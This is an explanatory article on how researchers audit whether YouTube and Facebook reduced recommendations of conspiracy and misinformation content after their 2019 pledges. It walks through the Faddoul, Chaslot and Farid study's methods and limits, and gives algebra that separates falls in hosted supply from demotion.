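# Testing whether platforms keep their promises to recommend less misinformation and conspiracy content

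## What platforms promised and what a test must show

Platforms such as YouTube and Facebook use recommender systems, software that chooses which videos or posts to show each user. After years of criticism that this software spread misinformation (false or misleading claims) and conspiracy theories (explanations of events as secret plots by powerful groups), several companies promised to recommend less of both. The promise covers a large part of what people watch on YouTube, which says its recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or searches do.

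Researchers test these promises through external audits, which systematically check a platform's outputs without access to its internal systems. They record what the platform recommends over weeks or months, label the items that contain misinformation or conspiracy claims, and compare the results across periods. They usually report a recommendation share, which is the percentage of recommended items in a stated sample that contain such claims. If 80 of 1,000 recorded recommendations lead to conspiracy videos, the share is 8%. A later share of 4% would show a fall, but not its cause or whether people watched fewer such videos.

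### Where recommendations appear

YouTube recommends videos mainly in two places. The home page mixes personalised suggestions with subscriptions and recent news. The watch-next list, which YouTube labels "Up Next", appears while a video is playing and determines what plays next when autoplay is on. Search results are separate because they respond to a query, so a page full of flat-earth videos may simply reflect a search for flat-earth videos.

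Most recommendations are personalised. YouTube compares a user's viewing with that of people with similar habits, and it uses clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes to predict what the user will want. A tennis fan may receive jazz videos because other people who liked the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. Default recommendations are those YouTube makes without a viewing history. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected default recommendations for *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. They sent requests from US internet addresses without any identifying cookie, so they recorded videos that YouTube marked "recommended" but none marked "recommended for you".

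Default recommendations are easier to compare from one day to the next because no user's changing habits affect them, but they may differ considerably from what a given person sees. Faddoul and colleagues expected people with a history of watching conspiracy videos to receive more of them, and could not tell whether personalised recommendations had changed at the same pace as the default ones. Researchers can get closer to what users see with scripted accounts, which are automated to imitate a user and build up a viewing history. With either method, an audit of the watch-next list needs a seed, which is a channel, video or search query from which to start collecting. An audit that uses news channels as seeds measures what YouTube recommends after news videos, which may be quite different from what it recommends after videos about ancient aliens.

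### Removal, demotion, demonetisation and labelling

A platform that objects to a video can remove, demote, demonetise or label it. Removal deletes the video or the whole account behind it. Demotion leaves the video on the platform, but the platform recommends it less or not at all. Demonetisation cuts the uploader's advertising income; on YouTube the video then carries limited ads or none. Labelling adds information for the viewer, such as the panel of basic science that YouTube attaches to videos urging people to skip the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Facebook has grouped its measures under "remove, reduce, and inform" since 2016, according to *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019), and its parent company, Meta, keeps the same three headings in *Taking action*.

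To decide which videos to demote, YouTube pays outside evaluators to rate a sample. Each video in the sample gets up to nine opinions, and medical doctors assess claims about treatments. YouTube then trains machine-learning models to imitate those ratings across the whole site. Its recommender gathers a few hundred candidate videos for a user and then ranks them. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, distinguishes three ways a platform can act on a rating. It can exclude a video from the candidates, so that no one receives it as a recommendation. It can leave the video in but rank it lower, in which case a user whose history matches it closely may still see it near the top. Or it can do either of these only for some users, for instance by age or region.

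Of the four measures, demotion is the hardest to observe from outside. A deleted video leaves a dead link, and a label is visible to viewers. Demonetisation has been less consistently visible. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023) recounts that uploaders usually could not tell which of their videos had lost advertising until YouTube began disclosing this for each video in 2018. A demoted video still plays, collects comments and appears for anyone who has the link. Its uploader may notice a drop in traffic, but this could equally come from a bored audience, stronger competitors or a general change in ranking. Gillespie adds that today's viewers partly determine who sees a video tomorrow, so the effects of a demotion accumulate, and there is no "normal" reach to compare with the video's actual reach.

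Demotion can still be detected. Leerssen notes that researchers who use bots or volunteers to collect rankings on a large scale have exposed demotions that the platforms had not disclosed. Drastic exclusions are the easiest to find, and a platform that lowered a video's ranking a little each week would be much harder to catch.

### The pledges of 2019 and 2020

YouTube announced its change on 25 January 2019, a day after BuzzFeed published a feature on how YouTube's recommendations steered viewers toward controversial or even prohibited videos, as Kelleher reported in *Up Next* (2019). YouTube promised to recommend less "borderline content", its term for material that comes close to breaking its rules without breaking them, and fewer videos that could "misinform users in harmful ways". It gave three examples: videos that advertise fake miracle cures for serious illnesses, videos that present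 the earth as flat, and videos that tell obvious falsehoods about events such as the 9/11 attacks.

YouTube set limits on the promise in the same post. The videos would stay online and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. The change would apply to less than one percent of YouTube's content and would be gradual, starting with a very small set of videos in the United States.

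YouTube reported progress twice that year. On 5 June, in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, it said that watch time from recommendations of this content had dropped by over 50% in the US. On 3 December, in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, it reported an average drop of 70%, this time only for recommendations of channels the viewer does not subscribe to, and credited more than 30 changes made since January. YouTube has not released the data behind either figure, as WIRED pointed out in *YouTube’s Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*.

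YouTube made a different kind of pledge on 9 December 2020. In *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020), it promised to remove videos alleging that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome of that year's presidential election. The rule covered only videos uploaded on or after that day, with exceptions for news coverage and for commentary that gave enough educational or documentary context. YouTube withdrew the rule in June 2023 in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023). A simple way to test a removal pledge is to look for videos that should be gone. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, did this and reported in *Broken Promises* (2020) that violations were rampant more than a week after the announcement. But YouTube had said that enforcement would "ramp up in the weeks to come", so violations found that early could reflect either gradual enforcement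 or a broken promise.

Facebook made a comparable pledge about vaccines on 7 March 2019. In *Combatting Vaccine Misinformation*, Bickert (2019) wrote that the company would lower the ranking of groups and Pages that spread vaccine misinformation in its News Feed and Search, and leave them out of recommendations. Instagram, which Facebook owns, would stop showing or recommending such content on its Explore and hashtag pages. This pledge is easier to test than YouTube's for two reasons. First, it bases its definition of misinformation on hoaxes that bodies such as the World Health Organization had publicly identified, so an outsider can start from the same list. Second, one clear case of an excluded group being recommended is enough to show that the promise was broken, whereas testing a promise to recommend something less requires a comparison over time.

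### What a tester must fix first

YouTube's 2019 pledge, read together with the 70% figure, shows how much a tester has to settle before collecting any data.

The first and worst problem is knowing which content the promise covered. "Close to the line" and three examples do not amount to a definition. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, point out that YouTube does not identify the videos it has flagged. Outsiders therefore do not know which videos the company actually applied its policy to, or when. They have to substitute their own category, such as "conspiracy videos", which will include some videos YouTube never meant to demote and miss some that it did. YouTube's category was also changing. In June 2019 the company expected to apply the policy to "even more borderline videos", and its December post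 does not make clear whether it recalculated the January level for the wider set.

Surface and country are simpler, though they still rule out some tests. The pledge does not cover search results or recommendations to subscribers, so finding a flat-earth video in either does not contradict it. The 70% figure applies to the United States. By December 2019 YouTube had extended the change to the UK, Ireland, South Africa and other English-language markets, and had begun extending it to Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. YouTube says the change had reached every market by March 2021. An audit run from Berlin in the spring of 2019 would have tested a policy that did not yet apply there.

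Then there is the quantity. The promise was about recommendations and the reported results were about watch time, which is roughly a product:

watch time = recommendations shown × chance of a click × minutes watched per click

Suppose YouTube showed 40% fewer borderline recommendations, and each one led to half as much watch time as before. Total watch time from these recommendations would fall by 70%, to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of its old level. An audit that counted recommendations would find a drop of only 40%, and both figures would be right. YouTube has not been consistent about which measure it reports. Google's India blog carried the June post, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), but changed the measure that had dropped by over 50% to the "number of views" from recommendations. Views and watch time can change by different amounts, since a viewer may click as often as before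 but stop watching sooner. Press reports were looser still. South China Morning Post's *What’s happened to those conspiracy theory videos on YouTube?* described the 70% as a fall in the time US viewers spent on borderline videos, without mentioning recommendations in that sentence.

Finally, a test needs a baseline and a start date for the change. A footnote to the December post compares the average for 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level "when we first started taking action" in January. The June post gives no dates for its comparison. Gillespie reports that the practice had already been in place for a few months or more when YouTube announced it, so an outsider who starts the "after" period on 25 January may be counting treated weeks as "before". Because the rollout was gradual, the "after" period also includes weeks when the change was only partly in place.

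### Three questions

Even with all of this settled, "did YouTube keep its promise?" contains three questions, and an answer to one does not answer the others.

An audit can show whether recommendations changed for the surface, seeds and country it covers if it measures the recommendation share in the same way before and after.

If harmful content's share of recommendations falls, the policy may not be the cause, because the share also depends on hosted supply and on demand. Hosted supply is the amount of harmful content available on the platform, as a count or as a share of everything the system could recommend. Demand is what users search for, subscribe to and choose to watch, apart from what the platform recommends to them. If YouTube deleted half of all conspiracy videos and recommended the rest as readily as before, a share of 8% would fall to about 4% without any demotion. Removals could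 have lowered the share in 2019, since the June post that reported the 50% drop also announced the removal of videos denying the Holocaust or the Sandy Hook school shooting. A loss of public interest could also lower the share, because the recommender learns from what people watch. A test of demotion therefore needs to measure relative promotion, which is how likely a harmful item is to be recommended compared with another item in the same pool.

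To find out whether people saw less of this content, a test must measure exposure, meaning what people actually see or watch rather than what a platform offers them. Exposure can differ from both supply and recommendations. YouTube reports that uploaders post far more videos claiming the earth is flat than videos claiming it is round, but that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. In December 2020 YouTube acknowledged that some videos it did not recommend prominently still drew high views, sometimes from other sites. It later stated that most views of borderline content come from sources other than recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. Even a steep and real fall in those recommendations could therefore leave most of the viewing unchanged.

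## The daily record of YouTube's recommendations, 2018 to 2020

Faddoul and colleagues recorded YouTube's recommendations from October 2018, three months before YouTube announced its pledge, until February 2020. Few outsiders had started that early, and Buntain and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reconstruct recommendations they didn't collect at the time. The Faddoul study is therefore one of the few direct tests of whether YouTube's recommendations changed after January 2019.

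### Collecting the recommendations

The watch-next list depends on which video is playing, so the researchers first had to choose seed channels. They took the 250 most subscribed English-language channels, opened the latest video on each and recorded the next 20 recommendations. They then added whichever new channel appeared most often, and repeated the step until they had 12,000 channels. They used cluster analysis to sort these into groups of closely linked channels and kept one group, 1,103 news and information channels such as the BBC, CNN and Fox. Adding 43 similar channels by hand brought the total to 1,146. By the end, 1,080 remained, because the others had disappeared from YouTube or stopped posting.

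Every day the researchers recorded, without logging in, the first 20 watch-next recommendations for the latest video on each seed channel. The full list of seed channels produced up to 22,920 recommendations a day, and the researchers kept only those that led to the 1,000 most recommended videos. Over 15 months they analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

The results therefore apply to recommendations beside new videos from popular news channels, not to the home page or recommendations beside older videos. Keeping only 1,000 videos a day also removes those that YouTube recommended only occasionally. If YouTube cut its recommendations of a conspiracy video from 50 a day to two, the video could drop out of the data, and the measured fall would be slightly larger than the real one.

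### Labelling the videos

The researchers could not watch every video, so they trained a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples, to estimate how likely a video was to be a conspiracy video. They started with 200 conspiracy videos, taken from a book about such videos and from conspiracy forums on Reddit and 4chan, and 200 random YouTube videos. When they found videos the classifier had obviously got wrong, they added them to the examples with the correct label, and ended with 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others.

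A video counted as a conspiracy video when its main thesis largely met four criteria: it explained events as secret plots by powerful forces, contradicted scientific consensus, relied on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and could not be proved wrong.

The classifier uses only text. It scores four kinds of text separately and then combines the scores with these weights:

| Text | Weight |
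|---|---|
| Wording of the top 200 comments | 52% |
| Title, description and tags | 22% |
| Transcript of the video | 14% |
| Tone of the comments, such as toxicity, threats and profanity | 12% |

Almost two thirds of the classifier's score depends on viewers' comments, and only 14% on what people say in the video. Comments with words like "illuminati", "hoax" and "satanic" raise the score, while "cute", "game" and "food" lower it. Even the word "they" is a strong sign of a conspiracy video. Comments are useful because people who discuss one conspiracy theory often bring up others. But a video that debunks a theory can attract the same discussion, and Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier sometimes mislabelled such videos. When Buntain and colleagues reused the data to study sharing on other platforms, they found 28 videos from mainstream news channels among the 6,752 labelled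 as conspiratorial. Most were about UFOs, and one was titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens".

To check the classifier, the researchers labelled another 340 videos by hand, chosen so that their scores were spread evenly between 0 (very unlikely to be conspiratorial) and 1 (very likely). The scores matched the human labels well. For example, about 70% of videos with a score of 0.7 were conspiratorial. With a cut-off of 0.5, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial (its precision), and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos in the sample (its recall).

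The 78% precision and 86% recall describe the sample, but YouTube's recommendations contain far more low-scoring videos. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommended videos score above 0.5. At 78% precision, 39 of them are conspiratorial. If just 2% of the other 950 are also conspiratorial, the classifier misses 19, and its recall is 39 out of 58, or 67%. Recall in the daily data may therefore be well below 86%. Faddoul and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they corrected for videos flagged by mistake but not for videos missed. A constant rate of misses would lower the whole curve without changing its shape, so the measured trend would be wrong only if that rate changed over time.

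### Raw and weighted frequency

Faddoul and colleagues report two versions of the recommendation share. The raw frequency is the percentage of recommendations that are conspiratorial, with each flagged recommendation counted according to its score:

raw frequency = sum of the scores above 0.5 ÷ number of recommendations

A recommendation with a score of 0.75 counts as three quarters of a conspiratorial recommendation, and one with a score of 0.4 counts as zero. The weighted frequency also takes into account how many views the source video has, meaning the video beside which the recommendation appears:

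weighted frequency = sum of (score above 0.5 × views of the source video) ÷ sum of the views of the source video over all recommendations

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an audit has only two source videos, a small one with 100,000 views and a large one with 900,000, and records 20 recommendations beside each. In the first month, four recommendations beside the small video each score 0.75, and none beside the large video are conspiratorial. In the second month, none beside the small video are conspiratorial, and one beside the large video scores 0.8.

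| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 4 × 0.75 ÷ 40 = 7.5% | 0.8 ÷ 40 = 2% |
| Weighted frequency | 3 × 100,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1.5% | 0.8 × 900,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 3.6% |

The raw frequency falls by almost three quarters, while the weighted frequency more than doubles. The raw figure better describes how often YouTube recommends conspiracy videos across the seed channels. The weighted figure is closer to how many people are shown such a recommendation, though neither measures how many click on it.

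### The fall and the partial rebound

Around the end of 2018, the raw frequency peaked at almost 10% and the weighted frequency at almost 6%. YouTube made its announcement shortly afterwards. Faddoul and colleagues observed a consistent decline from April until early June, when the raw frequency briefly reached a low of 3%, about 70% below its peak. Buntain and colleagues saw no marked decline in the same data before March. A delay of a month or two fits the gradual change that YouTube had promised, but it also makes the timing weak evidence that YouTube's changes caused the decline, since other things could have changed in the meantime.

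The weighted frequency of conspiratorial recommendations reached its low in May and then rose steadily. According to a New York Times report on the study, republished by the NZ Herald, conspiratorial recommendations jumped back up just after YouTube announced its 50% reduction in June, then fluctuated for several months. By the end of the study, the weighted frequency was only 40% below its level at the time of the January announcement. WIRED later described this 40% as a drop from the 2018 peak in how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos, but the study gives it only for the weighted measure and only relative to the announcement.

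Faddoul and colleagues call YouTube's claims of a 50% and then a 70% reduction "mostly consistent" with their analysis. This seems somewhat generous, since YouTube's figures measure watch time, not the number of recommendations. The second claim is also harder to reconcile with the analysis, because YouTube's reported reduction grew between June and December while the weighted frequency was rising. Both can be true, for instance if viewers watched for less time, but the study provides no evidence of that.

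Faddoul and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the rebound. Uploaders may have found ways around YouTube's system, YouTube may have been replacing manual decisions with automated ones, or it may have relaxed its criteria because users were less engaged or dissatisfied. The researchers had no data to decide between these explanations, but their results for individual channels make the first less convincing, at least for the largest conspiracy channels.

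### Topics and channels

The fall was very uneven across topics. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations of videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three examples in YouTube's announcement. They also found few that denied the Sandy Hook shooting or offered alternative theories of the Kennedy assassination. Other themes remained common, including lost ancient technology, secret contact with aliens and the claim that climate change is a hoax.

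The researchers infer that YouTube paid closer attention to well-publicised theories. Hany Farid, one of the three, told the New York Times more bluntly, "They use the word 'can't' when they mean 'won't.'" The inference is plausible, but the study does not give separate counts for flat-earth or 9/11 videos before and after the announcement. These videos may always have been rare compared with news videos.

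The change is clearer in individual cases. According to the New York Times report, the study's data for December 2018 and January 2019 included 764 recommendations of a video about whether Emmanuel Macron was the Antichrist, and then the recommendations abruptly stopped. Videos promoting QAnon, the theory that a secret cabal of paedophiles controls the US government, received thousands of recommendations in early 2019 and far fewer later. But recommendations of videos by Perry Stone, a televangelist who preaches that world leaders worship the devil, increased steadily and reached nearly 8,000.

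The clearest pattern is in individual channels' shares of conspiratorial recommendations. Before April 2019, ten channels together received more than 20% of these recommendations. They included X22Report, Truthstream Media and the channel of David Icke, a British writer who claims that reptilians live among humans. Afterwards, their combined share was below 0.5%. The combined share of Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool rose from less than 0.5% to 25%.

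Faddoul and colleagues conclude that YouTube mostly selected whole channels for demotion and that the five rising channels seemed to benefit from "white-listed status". Most of the five mix ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones. The researchers also think the rise of these channels explains why the gap between the raw and the weighted frequency narrowed, because large channels like these draw viewers from mainstream channels.

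Most of the fall in raw frequency from 10% to 3% must have come from channels other than these ten. The ten channels made up a fifth of the 10% share at the peak, or 2 percentage points, so if YouTube had excluded only them and filled their places with ordinary videos, the raw frequency would have fallen to about 8%.

Another problem is that the researchers chose the ten channels because they ranked highest in the early period, and the five because they rose. Even if YouTube had changed nothing, the ten would tend to fall somewhat and the five to rise somewhat, because channels' popularity fluctuates. But this can't plausibly explain the ten channels' combined drop from over 20% to under 0.5%. Farid told WIRED that recommendations for them "basically went to zero", which looks like deliberate exclusion or removal.

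The evidence on the five rising channels is weaker. A few heavily recommended videos can make a channel rise a lot, and The Nimitz Encounters is about a reported UFO sighting by US Navy pilots, the subject on which the classifier mislabelled news clips. There is some separate evidence for Fox News. HuffPost's *YouTube's Conspiracy Theory Crackdown Has One Big Winner* reported that views of Fox News's biggest YouTube channels had risen sharply since late January 2019. Mark Ledwich, a software engineer who tracks recommendations between political channels, told HuffPost that the new algorithm was "definitely helping", although it may not have been the only cause. This rise does not necessarily mean that conspiracy theories on Fox News got more views.

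### Problems with the design

The most serious problem is the baseline, because the data cover less than four months before the announcement, and Faddoul and colleagues describe the end of 2018 as a "conspiracy boom". An audit that starts close to a peak will probably find a decline whatever the platform does. The starting point also affects the size of the decline. A drop from 10% to 3% is a fall of 70%, but if the usual level before the boom was 5%, the fall from that level was 40%. Nobody knows the usual level. The study also did not measure how much conspiracy content was on YouTube, so the boom could have ended without any demotion.

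The loss of 66 seed channels probably accounts for little of the decline. The study found that conspiratorial videos were more often followed by recommendations of other conspiratorial videos. If the lost channels were unusually conspiratorial, losing them would therefore lower the raw frequency even if the recommender hadn't changed. But suppose that 40% of the recommendations beside videos from those channels were conspiratorial, compared with 8% for the remaining 1,080. The overall figure would be 9.8% with all the channels and 8% without the 66, so even a difference this large would account for less than 2 of the 7 percentage points.

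The effect of missing videos is harder to assess. The analysis excludes videos that disappeared before the researchers could label them and videos with comments turned off, and both are more common than average among conspiratorial videos. If either became more common during 2019, the measured share would fall even while YouTube kept recommending the same material. Many videos did disappear over longer periods. Buntain and colleagues later collected all available videos from 80 conspiracy-oriented channels and found that 372 of the 2,987 videos they expected from the original data were missing. Many of the missing videos they looked up were deleted or private. But these videos had stayed online long enough for Faddoul and colleagues to label them, so the figure does not show how many disappeared too early to be counted.

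The vocabulary of conspiracy theories also changes, and a classifier trained on older examples may miss new ones. If recall fell from 80% to 60% during the year, a constant true share of 10% would appear to fall from 8% to 6%. Faddoul and colleagues give one set of accuracy figures for the whole period, so readers cannot tell whether recall fell. It is unlikely to be the main explanation, because uploaders can reword their titles to avoid detection but have less control over the comments, which have most of the weight in the classifier. A steady loss of recall would also have pushed the measured share further down after June 2019, but the share rose.

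Vocabulary matters more for the coronavirus finding. The researchers detected no conspiratorial recommendations about the outbreak, although YouTube hosted many such videos, and they took this as proof that YouTube could act effectively when it wanted to. But the data end in February 2020, when the subject was new and the classifier had probably seen few or no examples of it.

A later audit found more mixed results. Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *What's "Up Next"?*, searched YouTube daily for "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty" from 7 March to 22 April 2020. For each search they took 20 recent videos, recorded the top five recommendations beside each, and followed these recommendations for two further steps, again without logging in. They saw signs that YouTube was boosting established media outlets, as it had said it would, but it still recommended misleading and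 controversial videos. Because they used an Australian internet address and started from search results, their findings do not continue the earlier series.

YouTube's main objection was that most people do not use the site logged out. Its spokesman, Farshad Shadloo, also told the New York Times that the list of seed channels was subjective and did not represent what is popular on YouTube. The researchers replied that they had chosen the most popular and most recommended news-related channels. The newspaper asked Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, to review the study. He considered it valid to track the rate of conspiratorial recommendations over time while logged out, but said the study could not support conclusions about the effect on users. He and his students had given up their own research on whether YouTube radicalises people because they could not examine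 personalised recommendations.

A logged-out audit can show that YouTube changed its default recommendations, which is part of what it promised, but cannot test the 70% figure, which includes personalised recommendations. Few researchers had solved this problem at the time. In *Systematic review*, Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) examined 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to problematic content, and only four of the studies took personalisation into account. Yesilada and Lewandowsky counted Faddoul and colleagues' study among seven with mixed results.

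People disagree about what counts as a conspiracy video. A Fox News clip called "The truth about global warming" received 15,240 recommendations in the study, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Look at YouTube's Recommendations of Conspiracy Theories*. The newspaper used the clip as an example of mainstream channels posting discredited views, and added that some videos are not clear-cut conspiracy theories. Perry Stone told the newspaper he was "amused" that researchers considered parts of his teaching conspiratorial.

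The same difficulty arises with less famous cases. For an early version of their study, Buntain and colleagues checked 30 videos popular in conspiracy forums on Reddit. They judged that 73% advanced a specific conspiracy theory and that the rest were merely related to one. The latter included an excerpt from the Golden Globes in which the hosts mentioned vaccinations. Faddoul and colleagues do not report how often two people labelling the same video agreed, so their classifier's accuracy measures how well it reproduces their own judgement.

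Whether YouTube shared that judgement also matters for testing its promise. It apparently did to some extent on climate change, since Shadloo listed climate misinformation among the content YouTube had worked to recommend less. YouTube has not said whether this included the Fox News clip.

### Political channels in February 2019

A second audit used a fixed list of channels, so it did not need to label individual videos. Nicolas Suzor of the Queensland University of Technology examined recommendations of videos from the "Alternative Influence Network", a group of political channels that Rebecca Lewis had identified in Data & Society's *Alternative Influence*. These channels present themselves as an alternative to mainstream news and commentary, and many are on the far right. According to a summary by Buntain and colleagues, Suzor sampled 3.6 million YouTube videos and found that the share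 of recommendations leading to videos from the network fell from 7.8% in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February.

This fall of about 95% was much more sudden than the decline in conspiracy videos, which became consistent only in April. The two audits could both be right about the timing, because they measured almost entirely different content. When Buntain and colleagues compared the 6,752 conspiracy videos with 40,764 videos from the political network, they found only 32 in both. YouTube may have changed its treatment of different kinds of content at different times, as one would expect if it made more than 30 separate changes during the year.

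The Queensland figures have their own weaknesses. They rely on a list of channels, which avoids depending on changing vocabulary or viewers' comments but treats a channel's harmless videos the same as its worst ones. Both periods compared come after the announcement, and two weeks is a very short baseline. Still, a gradual loss of public interest is unlikely to have cut the share to a twentieth within a few weeks. A change to the recommender is a more likely explanation, particularly as most of the network's videos were still online that July. It is less certain that this was the change YouTube had announced, because the January pledge did not mention political commentary.

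## Separating a change in recommending from a change in what is hosted

Faddoul and colleagues did not measure how much conspiracy content the platform hosted, so their data cannot show how much of the fall in its share of recommendations came from the recommender. Simple algebra shows how supply and promotion combine, and how far supply would have to shrink to explain a given fall on its own.

### How supply and promotion combine

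Take a pool of N videos that a platform could recommend. Call the harmful share of this pool h and the recommendation share R. Relative promotion, q, is the average number of recommendations per harmful video divided by the average for the other videos in the pool. If the platform recommends each ordinary video r times on average, it recommends each harmful one qr times. The harmful videos then receive hN × qr recommendations, and the others receive (1 − h)N × r. N and r cancel out, which leaves

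R = hq ÷ (hq + 1 − h)

The relationship is simpler in odds, meaning a share divided by the remainder. A share of 20%, for example, has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. In these terms,

odds(R) = q × odds(h)

This follows from the definitions alone, so it is true of any recommender. When q is 1, the platform recommends harmful videos as often as others, and R equals h. An audit that records only R gives the product of q and odds(h), but many different pairs of values have the same product.

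Here is an invented example. At first 5% of the pool is harmful and the platform recommends harmful videos twice as often as others, so the recommendation share is 9.5%. It then falls to 3%. Three quite different histories fit:

| | h | q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 2 | 9.5% |
| After demotion alone | 5% | 0.59 | 3% |
| After a fall in supply alone | 1.5% | 2 | 3% |
| After both | 3% | 1 | 3% |

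In the second row, the platform has gone from favouring harmful videos to holding them back. In the third, it favours them as much as before but hosts far fewer of them. An audit would record the same two numbers, 9.5% and 3%, in every case.

The real fall in raw frequency was of similar size, from almost 10% to 3%, a fall of about 72% in the odds. If relative promotion had stayed the same, the odds of h would have had to fall by the same proportion in about five months.

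Deletions alone probably could not do this. Srba, Moro and colleagues (*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, 2022) audited YouTube with scripted accounts in March 2021 and checked a year later which videos were still there. Of 449 videos that promoted misinformation, 64 (14%) were gone, compared with 49 (just under 2%) of 2,802 neutral or debunking videos. With q constant, losses like these would lower a recommendation share of 10% to about 8.8%. However, YouTube may have deleted conspiracy videos faster in 2019, and counting deletions does not capture changes in new uploads.

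### Dividing the fall between the two

When both factors change, as in the last row of the table, it is natural to ask how much each contributed. Logarithms give one answer, because they turn the product into a sum:

log odds(R) = log q + log odds(h)

In the example, the natural logarithm of odds(R) falls by 1.22. The halving of q accounts for 0.69 of this and the fall in supply for 0.53. About 57% of the change therefore comes from promotion and 43% from supply, whichever factor changed first.

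Few people think in log-odds, however, and in percentage points the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. If q falls first, from 2 to 1 while h is still 5%, the recommendation share drops from 9.5% to 5%, or 4.5 points, and the later fall in supply removes another 2.0 points. If supply falls first, the share drops from 9.5% to 5.8%, or 3.7 points, and the change in q then removes 2.8 points.

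So demotion accounts for either 69% or 43% of the same fall, depending on which factor changes first. The factors multiply, so the first to change acts on a larger share. Averaging the two orders gives 3.7 points for promotion and 2.8 for supply, close to the log-odds split, but this is only a reasonable convention. A company that wanted credit for demotion could choose the order that gives 69% without making an arithmetic error.

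### What else changes relative promotion

Even a perfect estimate of q would not isolate the effect of the policy, because q measures what the recommender did but not why. For example, if people stop clicking on videos about secret alien contact, q will fall without any decision by the company.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the same ambiguity in advertising. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. She then collected advertisements for more than 2,000 names and found that they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. Her audit could not establish whether advertisers had deliberately targeted those names or had given Google several versions of the text, from which its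 system picked whichever drew the most clicks for each name.

Audience response can also prolong a policy's effect or push it in an unexpected direction. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo and Yao, 2026) studied a large field experiment on a short-video platform. A campaign meant to weaken late-night viewing habits instead raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo and Yao attribute this to the recommender learning from the campaign's data, which revealed strong demand for the promoted content. The experiment did not concern misinformation, and it promoted content instead of demoting it, so it gives no estimate for YouTube's case, but it does show that q can keep changing after the company stops intervening.

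Video age is another likely explanation for a fall in q. If a recommender favours videos less than a week old, and conspiracy channels post heavily in December but rarely in May, their average video will be older in May. This will lower q even if the platform still treats videos of any given age the same way.

Removing videos can also lower q. Another invented pool has 950 ordinary videos and 50 harmful ones. The platform recommends each ordinary video and 40 of the harmful ones once a day, but recommends the other ten harmful videos, which are hits, six times a day each. The harmful videos receive 100 recommendations a day, an average of two each, so q is 2 and R is 9.5%. If the platform deletes the ten hits, q falls to 1 and R to 4%. The log-odds method would attribute about three quarters of the fall in R to a change in promotion, although the platform has not demoted anything.

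A researcher can avoid this last error by following the same videos, or at least the same channels, through the whole period. If the platform recommends the surviving videos less often than before, the deletion of other videos did not directly cause the drop. But following the same videos makes the problem of age worse, because they all get older. The fairest comparison is between harmful and ordinary videos that were posted at the same time and stayed online.

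### When supply is part of the policy's effect

Changes in supply are often confounders, meaning that they affect the outcome independently of the policy and can be mistaken for its effect. Srba and colleagues found several when they compared their results from 2021 with an audit from 2019. Results for the chemtrails theory, which holds that aircraft secretly spray chemicals, included a new Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title. COVID-19 seemed to have changed the results about vaccination. For the flat-earth theory, a single conspiracy channel had become more active.

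The song could lower h even if no conspiracy videos disappeared. If 40 of 100 videos about chemtrails promote the theory and fans then upload 60 videos of the song, the harmful share drops from 40% to 25%. Supply measured as a share therefore depends on the other videos in the pool as well as the harmful ones.

A policy can also reduce the amount of misinformation a platform hosts. The platform may remove videos, or it may recommend a channel so rarely that its owner gives up, moves to another site or switches to other subjects. If a researcher adjusts for a fall in supply that the policy caused, they subtract part of the policy's effect.

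*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) gives some reason to expect such responses. It describes an "exposure game" in which creators compete for limited attention by making whatever the algorithm ranks highly. The paper cites a case from Poland, where a change to Facebook's ranking led to more negative political messaging. In the model, even technical changes that seem unrelated to creators' incentives can determine whether the competition has one stable outcome, several or none. Demotion might therefore deter some uploaders and lead others to disguise the same claims, and it is hard to predict which response will be more common.

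How much this matters is clear from the mixed case in the first example, where h fell from 5% to 3% and q from 2 to 1. Suppose the policy caused all of the change in q. What it did to the recommendation share still depends on what would have happened to supply without it:

| Supply without the policy | R without the policy | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 3% anyway | 5.8% | 2.8 points |
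| Falls to 4% | 7.7% | 4.7 points |
| Stays at 5% | 9.5% | 6.5 points |
| Rises to 7% because of a news event | 13.1% | 10.1 points |

The last row shows that a change in supply can hide an effect as well as imitate one. If the share of recommendations going to such content gradually rises again, as the weighted frequency did in the second half of 2019, that doesn't necessarily mean the platform relaxed its policy. The platform may have been hosting more of that content.

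Holding the supply of videos fixed isolates the effect of demotion, so it is the fairer test of YouTube's January 2019 pledge, which covered only recommendations. Testing whether all of YouTube's measures together reduced harmful recommendations requires the total effect, including removal and deterrence. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two or more, as in the first and third rows, so researchers should say which one they are reporting.

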